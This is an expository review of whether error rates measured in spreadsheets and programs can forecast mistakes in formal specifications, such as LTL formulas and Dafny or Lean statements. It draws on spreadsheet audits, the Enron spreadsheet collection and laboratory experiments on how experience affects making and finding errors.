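# Spreadsheet and software error rates as evidence about errors in formal specifications

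## What an error rate is and why specification authors might use one

A formal specification states, in a language with exact meaning, what a system must or must not do. Engineers write specifications for operating systems, compilers, cryptographic software and robots. An objective or a safety constraint for an AI system can also be written this way. People make mistakes when they write specifications, as they do in other writing. Researchers have counted the mistakes in spreadsheets and computer programs for decades, and a specification author might hope to use those counts to predict their own mistakes.

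### A robot and a door

Suppose the requirement is: whenever the door is open, the robot stays still until it closes. One language for writing this down is linear temporal logic (LTL), a small logic for describing how a system behaves over time. It treats a run of the system as an endless sequence of states, and it adds four operators to the ordinary "and", "or", "not" and "implies":

- `always x`: x holds in this state and in every later one.
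- `eventually x`: x holds at least once, now or later.
- `next x`: x holds in the next state.
- `x until y`: y holds now or later, and x holds in every state before that.

The last operator has a catch, because it obliges y to happen. The robot cannot promise that anyone will close the door, so the requirement needs a variant, "weak until", which also allows y never to happen as long as x holds forever. The catalogue of ready-made formulas in Specification Patterns' *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL* has a template for requirements of this type ("P is true after Q until R"). With the door and the robot filled in, it comes to:

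`always (open implies (still weak-until closed))`

Since "closed" just means "not open", this is equivalent to the shorter `always (open implies still)`, but the long version follows the English more closely. Now suppose the author leaves off the first word:

`open implies (still weak-until closed)`

Without `always` in front, the formula applies only to the first state of the run, though it still reads like the English sentence. If the door is closed in that state, the condition "open" is false, so the implication holds whatever happens in later states. The door can open in the second state and the robot can drive through it in the third, and the run still satisfies the formula.

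This is a realistic mistake. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) asked students and researchers to translate English sentences into LTL, and the most common type of error was a mishandled `always`, usually a missing one. Using the ordinary `until` would be the opposite mistake, because a robot that waits forever beside a door someone has propped open would violate that formula even though it did what the requirement asked.

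### What the tool checks

Software can compare a system with its specification. *Intent Formalization* (2026) distinguishes the specification, which describes what the code should do, from verification, which checks that the code does it. Tests check this for a finite number of inputs, while a proof can cover all of them. Neither checks whether the specification's author wrote down what they meant. Greenman and colleagues warn that if a user misunderstands their own formula, "the tool will blindly apply this property".

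*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a specification for sorting a list that requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets this specification, because nothing in an empty list is out of order. The specification omits the requirement that the output contain the same items as the input. Amster and colleagues also assembled 182 pairs of an English requirement and a specification, with a deliberate defect in one side of each pair. In one pair, the requirement is to remove the front element of an array, but a wrong index in the specification describes removing the last element. All 182 pass verification in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in automatic prover. Because the benchmark's designers only wanted defects that verify, the 100% pass rate doesn't measure how often real mistakes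 get through. It does show that a proof can succeed in many cases where the specification and the requirement disagree.

Specifications also have gaps outside benchmarks. *DafnyCert* (2026) recounts the case of IronFleet, a verified distributed system whose specification did not require each request to take effect exactly once. The implementation happened to ensure this anyway, so the gap did no harm. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), a report on security software that AI coding agents wrote and proved, describes a defect that the proofs missed. One routine in FrodoKEM, a cryptographic key-exchange scheme, always encoded two bits per coefficient, which is correct only for the smallest parameter set. The prover accepted every obligation about run-time errors, and the code passed the test vectors for the smallest set. Only tests with known answers for the larger sets exposed the defect.

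Mathematicians face the same problem when they use Lean, a programming language and proof assistant for writing mathematical statements and their proofs. A small trusted program checks every step of each proof. It checks the proof against the statement as written, so a theorem statement in Lean is a formal specification in the same sense as the door formula.

*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of specifications in Lean, identifies two main difficulties in writing them. The author has to make the specification strong enough to rule out wrong programs without excluding any correct ones, and has to settle on one reading of ambiguous prose. The door example has both difficulties. Dropping `always` makes the formula too weak, and choosing between the two versions of "until" means deciding whether the English sentence requires the door to close.

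### Counting errors

The denominator of an error rate is the number of *elements*, or countable units, in the artifact. An element is a formula cell in a spreadsheet, a line of code in a program, or a clause or whole formula in a specification.

The *base error rate* is the long-run number of errors per 100 actions of one kind. The term comes from general research on human error. Panko (2016), in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, puts the rate at 1 to 5 for simple but nontrivial mental work such as writing, calculating and programming. The rate depends on the action. *Exploring Human Factors in Spreadsheet Development* (2008) gives 0.5 to 2.4 errors per 100 words for spelling and about 5 per 100 for programming. *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) gives about 0.5 per 100 for flipping a switch and 2 to 5 per 100 for writing a line of code.

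The *cell error rate* is the share of a spreadsheet's cells that are wrong. Panko (2008), in *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors*, says that he and Halverson modelled it on the software industry's practice of counting faults per thousand lines of code. Researchers disagree about which cells to count. Powell, Baker and Lawson (2009), in *Errors in Operational Spreadsheets*, divide by the number of cells that contain formulas. *The Wall and The Ball* (2008) divides by the number of all cells, including titles and headings, because a wrong heading can also mislead a decision-maker.

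An *error instance* is one mistake, which can affect many cells if the author copies the formula. *Error Estimation in Large Spreadsheets using Bayesian Statistics* (2009) summarizes an audit of 50 working spreadsheets in which the average error instance involved about ten cells. Panko and Halverson argued for counting such an error once, in the cell where it began.

An invented example shows how much these choices matter. A spreadsheet has 300 filled cells, 100 of which contain formulas. Its author gets one formula wrong and copies it into nine other cells.

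| | Divided by 100 formula cells | Divided by all 300 cells |
|---|---|---|
| Counting all 10 wrong cells | 10% | 3.3% |
| Counting the mistake once | 1% | 0.33% |

So one mistake in one spreadsheet gives four different error rates, the highest thirty times the lowest. A "cell error rate of 2%" means little unless the reader knows the denominator and how copies were counted. Specifications have the same problem. If an author defines "open" wrongly and then uses it in ten clauses, that could count as one error or ten.

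The usual measure for programs is *defect density*, the number of defects per thousand lines of code at a stated stage of development. If 2% of lines are wrong, with one defect each, the density is 20. The stage matters because, according to Panko's 2016 survey, developers remove roughly 90% of a program's errors before delivery. The same program could have a density of 20 when its programmer hands it over for testing and 2 when the customer receives it.

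Programmers often distinguish a fault (the thing wrong in the program) from an error (the human action that put it there). Panko notes that spreadsheet researchers mostly use "error" for the thing wrong in the finished sheet, and the word has that meaning here too.

### Errors made, found and left over

People use "error rate" loosely for three quantities: how often an author makes errors, what share of them somebody finds, and how many remain. A *residual error* is one that is still present after the author's own checks, review and testing. If each person who checks finds a share *d* of the errors that reach them, the rates before and after that check are related by:

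rate remaining = rate before × (1 − *d*)

A 1984 study by Allwood, which Panko describes, illustrates the difference between the errors people make and the errors left in their finished work. Allwood observed students solving math problems and recorded 327 errors. About six in ten were slips of execution, such as miscalculations, and the students caught 83% of these on their own. Skipped steps made up only 9% of the errors, but the students caught none of them, so these omissions made up 29% of the errors in the final answers. The percentages imply that about a third of the 327 errors remained in the final answers, so someone who saw only the finished work would have underestimated the students' error rate by a factor of about three.

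Most published error rates for spreadsheets and programs come from finished work of this kind, so they already leave out whatever the author noticed and fixed along the way. *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development* (2008) makes this explicit: the "few percent" that human error research keeps finding are undetected and therefore uncorrected errors. They are the errors left when the author stops work, before anyone else has looked. Panko reports an average cell error rate of 3.9% across 14 laboratory studies, in which 967 people built spreadsheets alone. He also reports that participants in nine inspection experiments found 60% of errors on average. Putting the two together, one inspection would bring 3.9 errors per 100 cells down to about 1.6. (This is arithmetic on two separate sets of experiments, so it should only be taken as a rough guide.)

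Audits of spreadsheets in actual use have a different bias, because they count only the errors the auditor finds. If an auditor catches 60% of the errors and reports a rate of 1%, the true rate is about 1.7%. Powell and colleagues say that their procedure almost certainly gave an underestimate. They had no access to the people who built the spreadsheets, they accepted suspicious formulas when they could not be sure, and they had no way to find errors in how the builder had formulated the underlying problem. Similarly, an auditor given the faulty door formula without the English requirement could not tell that it was wrong, because the formula is legal LTL.

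### The inference

Why would the author of a specification want these numbers? Software developers already use them to plan. Panko points out that a typical fault rate lets developers estimate how many errors they should find when they inspect a module of known length. If a team expects 20 and finds 3, it has a reason to look again. Specification authors have had little of their own to go on. As recently as 2022, Greenman and colleagues knew of "virtually no work" on the human side of understanding LTL. Hence the temptation to borrow, with an argument that goes like this:

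1. People err at similar rates on tasks of similar difficulty.
2. Writing a formal specification is such a task: each element is about as hard to write as a line of code or a spreadsheet formula.
3. So one can forecast the error rate of a specification from the rates for code and spreadsheets.

The argument for applying spreadsheet error rates to formal specifications starts with human error in general. Panko writes that in the 1980s researchers in different fields found "nearly identical" error rates for tasks of comparable complexity. Panko (2008), in *Thinking is Bad*, sorts the tasks by level. People get mechanical actions such as typing or pointing at a cell right 99.5% to 99.8% of the time. For what he calls complex thoughts, such as writing a sentence, a line of code or a spreadsheet formula, accuracy falls to between 95% and 98%. The argument treats writing a clause of a specification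 as the same kind of task.

The error rates are similar, though "nearly identical" slightly overstates it. The four large collections of industrial code inspections in Panko's 2016 survey have average error rates between 1.9% and 3.7% of lines, about a twofold range, and the rates for laboratory spreadsheets are slightly higher. A forecast within a factor of two or three would still be useful to someone who has none. At 2% to 5% per clause, the author of a 200-clause specification should expect 4 to 10 wrong clauses before anyone else reviews it, and the chance that at least one clause is wrong rises with the number of clauses.

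The argument could fail in three places. One is the unit of size. The door requirement is one formula, but it contains three operators (`always`, `implies` and `weak-until`), and it isn't obvious whether a formula or an operator corresponds to a line of code.

Working conditions also differ. The participants in Panko's laboratory studies built spreadsheets alone, and Greenman and colleagues' respondents answered abstract questions without a tool to test their formulas. Someone writing a safety constraint for a real system may have such a tool, along with colleagues and several weeks to get it right.

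Last, an error rate does not measure the consequences of errors. Powell, Lawson and Baker (2008), in *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets*, examined 25 spreadsheets from five organizations and found that many of the errors had no effect on the numbers. An error rate counts harmless and harmful errors alike, so even an accurate forecast of the number of wrong clauses would not show how many of them let the robot move while the door is open.

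## Errors found in working spreadsheets

The best-known figures on errors in working spreadsheets come from Panko, who in 2005 pooled seven audits covering 88 spreadsheets in use at organizations. Of these, 94% contained errors, and on average 5.2% of the formula cells were wrong. The second figure would be more useful to a specification author because it is a rate per element, but it is the weaker of the two.

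### What lies behind the 5.2%

Only five of the seven audits counted wrong cells, and they covered 43 spreadsheets. Powell and colleagues checked the original studies and found that 30 of the 43 came from a single study, by Lawrence and Lee, of models for project financing. Lawrence and Lee had reported the share of cells that auditors raised "issues" about when they first reviewed the models, 6.9%, rather than an error rate. They didn't define an issue, and the modellers revised the models six times on average before finishing them, so most of the 5.2% consists of queries about early drafts.

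Without that study, the mean cell error rate falls to 1.3%, based on only 13 spreadsheets. The four remaining audits have rates between 0.4% and 3.0%. Powell and colleagues add that three of the seven sources were unpublished, and that most gave little or no information about how they defined or looked for errors. The definitions did differ. According to *Spreadsheet Risk Management in Organisations* (2010), the accounting firm KPMG, which audited 22 of the 88 spreadsheets, counted only significant errors.

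The 94% holds up better. If one drops Lawrence and Lee's 30 models, about 53 of the remaining 58 spreadsheets had errors, or 91%.

### An audit of 50 workbooks

Powell, Baker and Lawson then ran their own audit of 50 workbooks (spreadsheet files, which may each hold several sheets). They asked contributors for important, completed workbooks that had been in use for some time. The files came from consulting companies, a bank, a college, an energy company, a state agency, business school alumni and software vendors' websites, with no more than five from any one source. They left out very small workbooks and some that used complex macros.

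The auditors were students and recent graduates in business or engineering. All had several years' experience with Excel, none was a professional programmer, and each trained for about ten hours. They worked from the file alone, without talking to the person who built it.

Powell, Baker and Lawson (2008), in *An auditing protocol for spreadsheet models*, describe the procedure, which has eleven steps:

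1. Run two commercial auditing programs on the workbook.
2. Copy selected measurements from the programs into a record sheet.
3. Note the purpose of the workbook and of each sheet.
4. List the Excel functions it uses.
5. Follow up the first program's warnings, such as circular references.
6. Study the second program's maps, which show which cells hold labels, numbers or formulas and which formulas are copies.
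7. Follow up the second program's 25 tests, for instance for formulas that refer to blank cells.
8. Read every formula not yet examined.
9. Change the inputs and watch the outputs.
10. Rate the design.
11. Record the time taken.

The auditors found 44% of the error instances using the maps, more than with any other step, because a formula that breaks the pattern of its neighbours stands out on a map. They found another 18% by reading the remaining formulas one by one. An audit took 3.25 hours on average, with a range of 0.8 to 15.3 hours.

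The auditors recorded each error instance and the number of cells it affected. The researchers counted errors under a narrow definition, which includes only wrong results, and a broad one, which also includes poor practice, mostly numbers typed into formulas where the builder should have referred to an input cell.

| | Broad definition | Wrong results only |
|---|---|---|
| Workbooks with at least one error | 47 of 50 (94%) | 43 of 50 (86%) |
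| Error instances | 483 | 281 |
| Error cells | 4,855 | 2,353 |
| Share of all 270,722 formulas | 1.79% | 0.87% |
| Workbooks with a rate below 2% | 46% | 68% |
| Workbooks with a rate below 5% | 70% | 90% |
| Highest rate in any workbook | 28% | 17% |

Some cases could fit in either column. In one kind of case, the inputs listed inflation as 4% but a formula used 3.5%. Powell and colleagues counted this as a wrong result, although the output may have been the number the builder wanted. Their 94% matches Panko's figure only under the broad definition.

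The bottom three rows show that many workbooks had almost no errors and a few had very high error rates. Panko had treated an error rate of about 5% as the norm for many human activities, which would imply that most spreadsheets fall closer to the average than these did. Powell and colleagues conclude that the rate presumably depends on the situation being modelled and the developer's skill. Someone who used this study's 1% or 2% to predict the error rate of a particular artifact could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

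The averages are also calculated differently. The audit's 1.79% pools all the formulas, so large workbooks dominate it, and the largest, with more than 63,000 formulas, has nearly a quarter of the total. Panko's 5.2% and the corrected 1.3% give every spreadsheet equal weight. The audit's rate on that basis isn't published, but a minimum can be calculated from its table. Twelve workbooks had broad rates of at least 2% and below 5%, and another fifteen had rates of 5% or more, including one with 28%. Even if every other workbook had no errors, the average rate per workbook would be at least 2.4% (or 1.2% for wrong results only). The audit's results are therefore further above the corrected 1.3% than the published comparison suggests.

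Copying also makes these rates harder to apply to specifications, whose clauses are mostly written one at a time. The median workbook had 1,294 formulas, but only 105 were originals by one program's count and 193 by the other's. The rest were copies. Among the 47 workbooks with errors, the median number of error instances was 7. Dividing 7 by each count of originals gives roughly 4 to 7 errors per 100 original formulas, or 2 to 4 counting only the 58% of instances that gave wrong results. This estimate is crude, but it is close to the 2% to 5% error rate that Panko gives for writing a formula or a line of code. The much lower figure of 0.87% is partly due to the many correct copies in the denominator.

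### Errors the audit could not find

Powell and colleagues expect their figures to be too low because the auditors had only the files. For the same reason, the auditors could not detect most mistakes in the input data. An auditor who sees a plausible date in a cell cannot tell that it should have been a different one. Only 6 of the 483 error instances were wrong data, but this is not good evidence that people rarely mistype numbers.

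Thorne and Collins (2026), in *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure*, classified 121 publicly reported failures and attributed 19 to data entry. In one, a wrongly entered date in the calculation of a benchmark for Norway's sovereign wealth fund cost the fund about $92 million. Public failures aren't comparable with errors found in audits, since they reach the press because they were expensive or embarrassing. Still, data entry accounts for 16% of the failures and only 1% of the audited errors, and auditors' inability to spot bad data may well explain part of that large gap.

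*The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) raises a different objection, that the method may have missed the types of error that people make and software can't flag. The audit's results partly support this. The second program's tests flagged only 36% of the cells that the auditors eventually classed as errors, and 90% of its flags were on cells with nothing wrong. The auditors did read the remaining formulas themselves, but they had little time for each one. For a workbook of median size, 3.25 hours allows one to two minutes per original formula, including the time spent recording and classifying errors.

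The figures are too low, but nobody measured the auditors' success rate, so it is unclear by how much. If the auditors found 60% of the errors, like the participants in the inspection experiments that Panko surveyed, the true rates would be about 3% under the broad definition and 1.5% for wrong results. Even these corrected rates do not account for errors in which a workbook correctly calculates the wrong thing, which specification authors have most reason to worry about.

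### How many errors changed a result

*A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors* (Powell, Baker and Lawson, 2008) found mostly anecdotal evidence of how much errors change results. In one audit of a single spreadsheet, errors had changed the results by 1.2%. In another, about 3% of the cells in three large spreadsheets were wrong, but the auditors found no wildly wrong values that might have hurt the company. A third auditor found a 16% error in the results of one of two spreadsheets. People Panko interviewed guessed that 5% of spreadsheets had "serious" errors.

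In their own study, *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets*, the same three researchers did talk to the builders. Five organizations each provided five fairly large workbooks, built within the previous year by the people who volunteered them. Two researchers examined each workbook separately and combined their findings. They then took the list of issues to the builder, and each issue was classified as an error, poor practice or no error. Finally, they corrected the errors and recorded how much the relevant output changed.

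*In Pursuit of Spreadsheet Excellence* (Croll, 2008) reprints the results for each workbook. The researchers raised 381 issues, of which 117 were errors, and 70 of those errors changed an output. (Croll's text gives 177 and 79, but the rows of the table add up to 117 and 70.) Sixteen of the 25 workbooks contained at least one error, and 11 contained at least one that changed an output.

About 40% of the errors had no effect on the results, but in four workbooks the largest error changed an output by more than 100%. The largest effect in money was $110 million. The errors were also clustered, as in the bigger audit. Two workbooks from the same organization contained 66 of the 117 errors.

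The share of workbooks with errors, 64%, is well below the usual 90% or more. Croll suggests several explanations, including the choice of workbooks, the researchers' lack of domain knowledge and a real improvement in quality. The conversations with the builders probably contributed too, since fewer than a third of the issues still counted as errors afterwards. Builders can explain a formula that only looks wrong, but they also have some interest in defending their work. This is a reason to be even more careful with Lawrence and Lee's drafts. If the same proportion of their auditors' issues had turned out to be errors, the 6.9% would be about 2%. Nobody knows whether the two groups of auditors meant the same thing by an "issue", so this only shows how far the figure could fall.

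One of the five organizations, a small consulting company, had no errors in any of its workbooks, which Powell and colleagues called "thoughtfully designed, well documented, and error free". Croll calculates that the chance of this happening by luck is about 0.03%, and supposes that the company had a serious engineering process behind its spreadsheets. A direct count also makes luck an unlikely explanation. Nine of the 25 workbooks had no errors, and if those nine had been distributed at random, some organization would have had five of them about 1% of the time. But the company picked the files it sent, and no one documented how it built or checked them, so the result doesn't show which practices a specification author should copy.

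### The Enron spreadsheets

Audits like these are slow, and a sample of 25 or 50 workbooks is small. A much larger collection became available when investigators released the internal email of the bankrupt energy company Enron. *Enron's Spreadsheets and Related Emails* (Hermans and Murphy-Hill, 2014) extracted the attachments and analysed 15,770 different spreadsheets, 9,120 of which contained formulas. Nobody at Enron had selected these files for a researcher, which removes one of the main worries about the audits.

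The collection can't provide a cell error rate because, as Hermans and Murphy-Hill point out, nobody can tell which formulas are wrong without knowing what their builders intended. They instead counted the error values that Excel displays when it can't compute a result, such as `#DIV/0!` for a division by zero or `#REF!` for a reference to a cell that no longer exists. At least one such value appeared in 2,205 files, or 24% of those with formulas.

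About 1.66 million of the 20.3 million formulas (8.2%) showed an error value. This rate is not comparable with the 1.79% from the audit. More than half of the error values were `#N/A`, which Excel shows when a lookup finds no match, and the cause may simply be a missing entry. A missing entry may also cause a division by zero. Without these two types, the rate is 3.1%. Excel also generally passes an error value on to every formula that uses the affected cell, so one broken reference can produce errors across a sheet. One file contained more than 83,000 error values.

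These errors are also easy to notice. A builder who sees `#REF!` in a total knows that something is wrong, yet a quarter of the files with formulas still contained such errors when they were emailed. The corresponding mistakes in a specification would be the ones a tool rejects or warns about. A formula that adds up the wrong column displays an ordinary number, and a specification with a missing `always` likewise looks ordinary. A builder can try to catch such mistakes with a test formula, which checks a value and prints a warning if it is out of bounds, but only about 10% of the Enron files with formulas contained one.

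The collection is more useful for judging how typical the audited workbooks were. Jansen (2015), in *Enron versus EUSES*, compared the same files with EUSES, an older collection gathered mostly from the public web. The median Enron spreadsheet with formulas had 128 formulas, including 14 original ones, and the median EUSES spreadsheet had 73, including 10 original ones. The 50 audited workbooks had a median of 1,294 formulas, about ten times the Enron median. More than three quarters of the Enron files with formulas had fewer than that.

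The 94% figure comes from large, important workbooks and should not be applied to spreadsheets in general, because a large workbook offers more opportunities for error than a small one. Jansen found an Enron file with 175,568 formulas, far larger than any workbook in the audit. Specifications also vary in size, so even if most 1,000-formula workbooks contain an error, it does not follow that most 20-clause specifications do.

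### The 94% in recent reviews

*Spreadsheet quality assurance*, by Poon, Lau and colleagues (2023), states in its introduction that about 94% of spreadsheets in use "contained faults", and cites two earlier publications for the figure. The article itself is a literature review of 122 papers on spreadsheet quality, with journal papers going back to 1987. An August 2024 press notice, *Study finds 94% of business spreadsheets have critical errors* (2024), wrongly presents the figure as a finding of the review team, led by Pak-Lok Poon. The word "critical" in its headline is also absent from the article's sentence about the 94%.

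The number is therefore not evidence about spreadsheets in 2024, and it can't confirm the older audits if it merely repeats earlier work. The word "critical" is also a problem, because in the study that traced errors through to outputs, 44% of the workbooks (11 of 25) had an error that changed a result, and some of those changes were small. Poon and colleagues' own findings are about research, where they found more studies of testing and debugging than of specification, modelling and design. The stage of spreadsheet work most like writing a specification has thus had less attention than the later ones.

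Thorne and Collins's collection of failures is newer. Its 121 cases, dated from 1995 to 2026, come from the "horror stories" that the European Spreadsheet Risks Interest Group gathers from press and official reports. The cases can't yield an error rate, because nobody knows how many spreadsheets were in use over those years or how many failures stayed private. Thorne and Collins instead take their rate, roughly 1% to 5% of cells, from the older literature.

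Ordinary errors in formulas, data entry and data handling account for 71 of their 121 cases and appear in every period. In 1995 an accountant at Fidelity's Magellan fund left out a minus sign, which turned a $1.3 billion loss into a gain, and the fund had to withdraw a dividend it had announced. In 2026 a California county received $80 million too much because of a misaligned row in a file for distributing school funds. In another 12 cases no number was wrong, but someone had shared a file that still contained hidden rows, sheets or stored data. Cell error rates do not include failures of this kind.

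Thorne and Collins argue that how much depends on a spreadsheet, and whether anyone tests its output before acting on it, matter more than the size of the mistake, which rarely separates these cases from the thousands nobody hears about. In one of their examples, which is close to the case of a specification author, a spreadsheet used in designing a children's hospital in Edinburgh contained an error in the ventilation specification. Officials judged the finished building unsafe to open, and the repairs cost £16 million.

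## Whether experience lowers error rates and whether authors know they are wrong

Audits of working spreadsheets can't show whether skilled people make fewer errors. An expert's workbook may contain more errors than a beginner's simply because the expert took on a bigger task. Laboratory experiments avoid this problem by giving everyone the same task.

The spreadsheet experiments rule out the hope that an organization can get an error-free specification by picking an experienced author. They suggest that experience does lower the error rate, perhaps by half, but the evidence is thin. Experience also makes people faster at checking spreadsheets, but the evidence on speed doesn't cover building them.

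### Nine experienced users at IBM

Brown and Gould published one of the earliest experiments, *An Experimental Study of People Creating Spreadsheets*, in 1987. Their nine participants were IBM professionals with one to five years of experience, according to Kruck and Sheetz's *Spreadsheet Accuracy Theory*. Each built three spreadsheets from written problems, which the participants considered simpler than their usual work. Most spent little time planning.

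Reviews give two figures for how many of the 27 spreadsheets were wrong. Panko explains that 44% were wrong ignoring omissions, meaning things the problem called for that the author left out, and 63% counting them. That is 12 and 17 spreadsheets, so five had only omissions.

All nine people made at least one error, but this doesn't show that they were equally error-prone. If every spreadsheet had the same 63% chance of being wrong, all nine people would make at least one error in about six in ten experiments of this size. The same result could easily occur even if one or two of them were better than the rest. The experiment shows that a few years of experience do not eliminate errors, but it had no beginners for comparison, so it leaves open whether experience reduces them.

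The participants also rated their confidence in their spreadsheets, and the average answer was "quite confident". *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development* points out that this was only four on a five-point scale, which might mean moderate confidence.

Floyd and Pyun (1987), in *Errors in Spreadsheet Use*, videotaped 14 experienced users as they entered two spreadsheets and later modified them. They counted more than 450 errors, or about eight per person per task. The count covers errors made during the work, not just those left in the finished spreadsheets, so it is not comparable with Brown and Gould's. The study does show that experienced users often make errors as they work.

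### What a laboratory can count

Panko's average cell error rate of 3.9% comes from 14 laboratory studies. Audit figures leave out any errors the auditors missed, but in an experiment the researcher sets the problem and knows the right answer, which according to *Spreadsheet Errors* allows "100% error detection".

Laboratory experiments can miss errors that don't change the answer. In Panko's experiments on overconfidence, for example, a spreadsheet counted as correct if its final figures matched the standard solution, even if two errors had cancelled each other out or a bad habit had happened to do no harm. Experiments like these can detect every error that does change the answer because the problem has one intended reading, which the author of a real specification may not have.

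The average also covers very different results. Among the experiments in *Spreadsheet Errors*, a group of 14 experienced developers had the highest cell error rate, 21%. Another experienced group had a rate of 9.3%, while most of the undergraduates who worked alone on whole spreadsheets got between 2% and 6% of cells wrong. In the two studies of experienced people, the researchers counted errors before the participants had a chance to correct them and divided only by the number of formula cells, so the higher rates do not show that experience makes people worse. To measure the effect of experience, researchers would need to give people with different levels of experience the same task and count their errors in the same way.

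### The wall

Panko designed such a task and kept it simple so that nobody could blame the errors on a lack of special knowledge. Participants build a spreadsheet for a bid on a wall 20 feet long, 6 feet high and 2 feet thick. The customer can choose brick, at $2 per cubic foot, or lava rock, at $3. Two people each work three eight-hour days at $10 an hour. Fringe benefits add 20% to wages, and the bid must add a 30% profit margin to the expected cost.

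The model solution has 25 cells. Two people work 24 hours each, or 48 hours in total, so wages are $480, or $576 with benefits. The wall is 240 cubic feet and needs $480 of brick. Labour and brick together cost $1,056, and adding 30% gives a bid of $1,373.

Panko (1996), in *Hitting the Wall*, gave 72 undergraduates this task to do at home within 45 minutes. Only 6% rated it as difficult, but 27 of the 72 spreadsheets (38%) were wrong. They contained 30 errors, which is 1.7% of the cells in the model solution. In eleven of the errors, the student forgot that the crew had two people. For the brick wall, this mistake alone lowers the bid to $998, which is less than the wall costs to build.

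Panko and Sprague later compared three groups on the same task:

| Group | People | Spreadsheets wrong | Cells wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates | 102 | 35% | 2.2% |
| MBA students with little or no experience of building spreadsheets at work | 26 | 35% | 2.1% |
| MBA students with at least 250 hours of such experience | 17 | 24% | 1.1% |

They found no statistically significant difference between the groups. *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development* calls the error rates "almost identical", which is wrong for the experienced students, whose cell error rate was half that of the others.

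The groups were too small to show a difference reliably. Four of the 17 experienced students got the wall task wrong, and about six would have if they had been no better than the rest, so the difference is only two people. Even if experience halved the share of wrong spreadsheets, from 35% to 17.5%, a standard two-sided test against the other 128 students would detect this only if at most one of the 17 made an error, which would happen less than one time in five. For a good chance of detecting such an effect, the researchers would have needed about 100 people in each group. In *Improving Methodology in Spreadsheet Error Research*, Panko himself asks for at least 30 to 50 people per condition and adds that the wall is a problematic task because people make so few errors on it.

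The result is therefore compatible with both no effect and a large one. Other evidence favours a moderate effect. Panko's 2016 survey reports that studies comparing inexperienced and experienced people commonly find an error ratio of about two to one. The cell error rates for the wall, 2.2% and 1.1%, fit that ratio.

One comparison found a statistically significant difference. Kruck and Sheetz describe a 1996 study by Panko and Halverson in which 57% of the spreadsheets by experienced MBA students were wrong, against 79% of those by undergraduate novices. The experienced students averaged 630 hours of practice. (Kruck and Sheetz also give them a cell error rate of 0.9%, but this looks like a slip for 0.9 errors per spreadsheet, because so low a rate could not put errors in 57% of spreadsheets with about 40 cells each.) However, the experienced MBA students did not differ significantly from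 novice MBA students, so the undergraduates may have done worse because they had less practice or because they differed from MBA students in some other way.

The difficulty of the task appears to matter more than experience. Undergraduates working alone got 35% of their spreadsheets wrong on Panko's wall task, but 86% wrong on another of his tasks, a two-year income statement. *The Wall and The Ball* describes a study in which 11 people, most of them academics, received the wall task and a harder problem about filling balloons with gas, which required some algebra. Two of the 11 wall solutions were wrong. Only seven people handed in a solution to the balloon problem, and five of those were wrong. This sample is tiny, but both comparisons suggest that specification authors should worry at least as much about how hard a requirement is to express as about their own experience.

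### Finding errors in other people's spreadsheets

An experienced person might make nearly as many errors as a beginner and still be better at finding them. Galletta, Abraham and colleagues tested this in *An empirical study of spreadsheet error-finding performance* (1993). They asked 30 certified public accountants and 30 MBA students to find errors planted in six small spreadsheets, with up to two errors in each. On average, the participants found about 55% of the errors, although these were simple and conspicuous.

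The study's results were more mixed than Panko's survey suggests, which says that spreadsheet experience shortened the inspection and had no effect on the number of errors found. Expertise in accounting and expertise in spreadsheets both helped people find errors overall, and people with both found the most errors in the shortest time. Accountants were better at finding accounting errors, but spreadsheet experts were no better than novices at finding errors in formulas, where one would expect their experience to help most. If specifications are similar, a reviewer who knows the robot may catch errors that an expert in temporal logic would miss.

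A later experiment got a different result for formulas. Bishop and McDaid (2008), in *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction*, gave 13 professionals (mostly accountants or financial analysts) and 34 second-year accounting and finance students a workbook with 42 planted errors and asked them to correct any they found.

| Type of error | Number planted | Corrected by professionals | Corrected by students |
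|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 26 | 79% | 63% |
| Violation of a stated company rule | 4 | 85% | 65% |
| Data entry | 8 | 68% | 63% |
| Clerical, such as spelling | 4 | 17% | 11% |
| All | 42 | 72% | 58% |

Bishop and McDaid (2008), in *Spreadsheet End-User Behaviour Analysis*, report that the overall difference between professionals and students was highly significant, and that the differences for formulas and rules were significant to a lesser degree. The professionals were also faster, averaging 28 minutes against the students' 36.

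These professionals did better on formulas, but Galletta's experts did not. Bishop and McDaid suggest this is because Galletta and colleagues relied on people's own reports of their expertise, whereas the 13 professionals were known to work with spreadsheets. That is plausible, since people's ratings of their own skill are not always informative. In Panko's 1996 wall experiment, students who got the wall wrong rated their spreadsheet expertise as highly as students who got it right. Bishop and McDaid's two groups also worked under different conditions, the professionals in their own time with no limit and the students during a class.

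Even if experience explains the whole difference, the effect is modest. The professionals left 28% of the errors in place and the students left 42%, so a professional's check would leave about two thirds as many errors as a student's. Experience did not help with every error. One formula compared a total with a limit of 7,000 when the instructions gave the limit as 70,000. Only 38% of the professionals corrected it, compared with 58% of the students. Nearly all the professionals had looked at the cell exactly twice. On another formula, which referred to the wrong cell on a different sheet, 46% of the professionals noticed the error but replaced it with another error.

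The professionals may have done better partly because they were more thorough. Bishop and McDaid recorded which cells each person selected, and a larger share of the professionals than of the students looked at each cell. When a row or column held copies of the same formula, people, especially the students, tended to check the first cell and skip many of the others. Across both groups, the share of cells a person inspected accounted for about 64% of the variation in the number of errors they corrected. This figure overstates the effect of looking, because editing a cell counted as inspecting it and correcting an error requires editing a cell.

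Bishop and McDaid also calculated how many errors students would correct in groups of three if they pooled what they had found separately. On average, a group would have corrected 81%, more than the average professional working alone. The groups were hypothetical, and the calculation assumes that students would lose none of their findings when pooling them. The result is close to the 83% that real groups of three reached in an earlier experiment by Panko. Someone who can't find an experienced reviewer for a specification might do as well with several inexperienced ones.

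### Finding one's own errors

Authors are much worse at finding errors in their own work. In the 1996 wall experiment, Panko spent 20 minutes teaching the students how to check a spreadsheet, then handed their models back and asked them to correct any errors, without saying whether there were any. Of 19 students whose models were wrong, only three (16%) found and fixed the problem.

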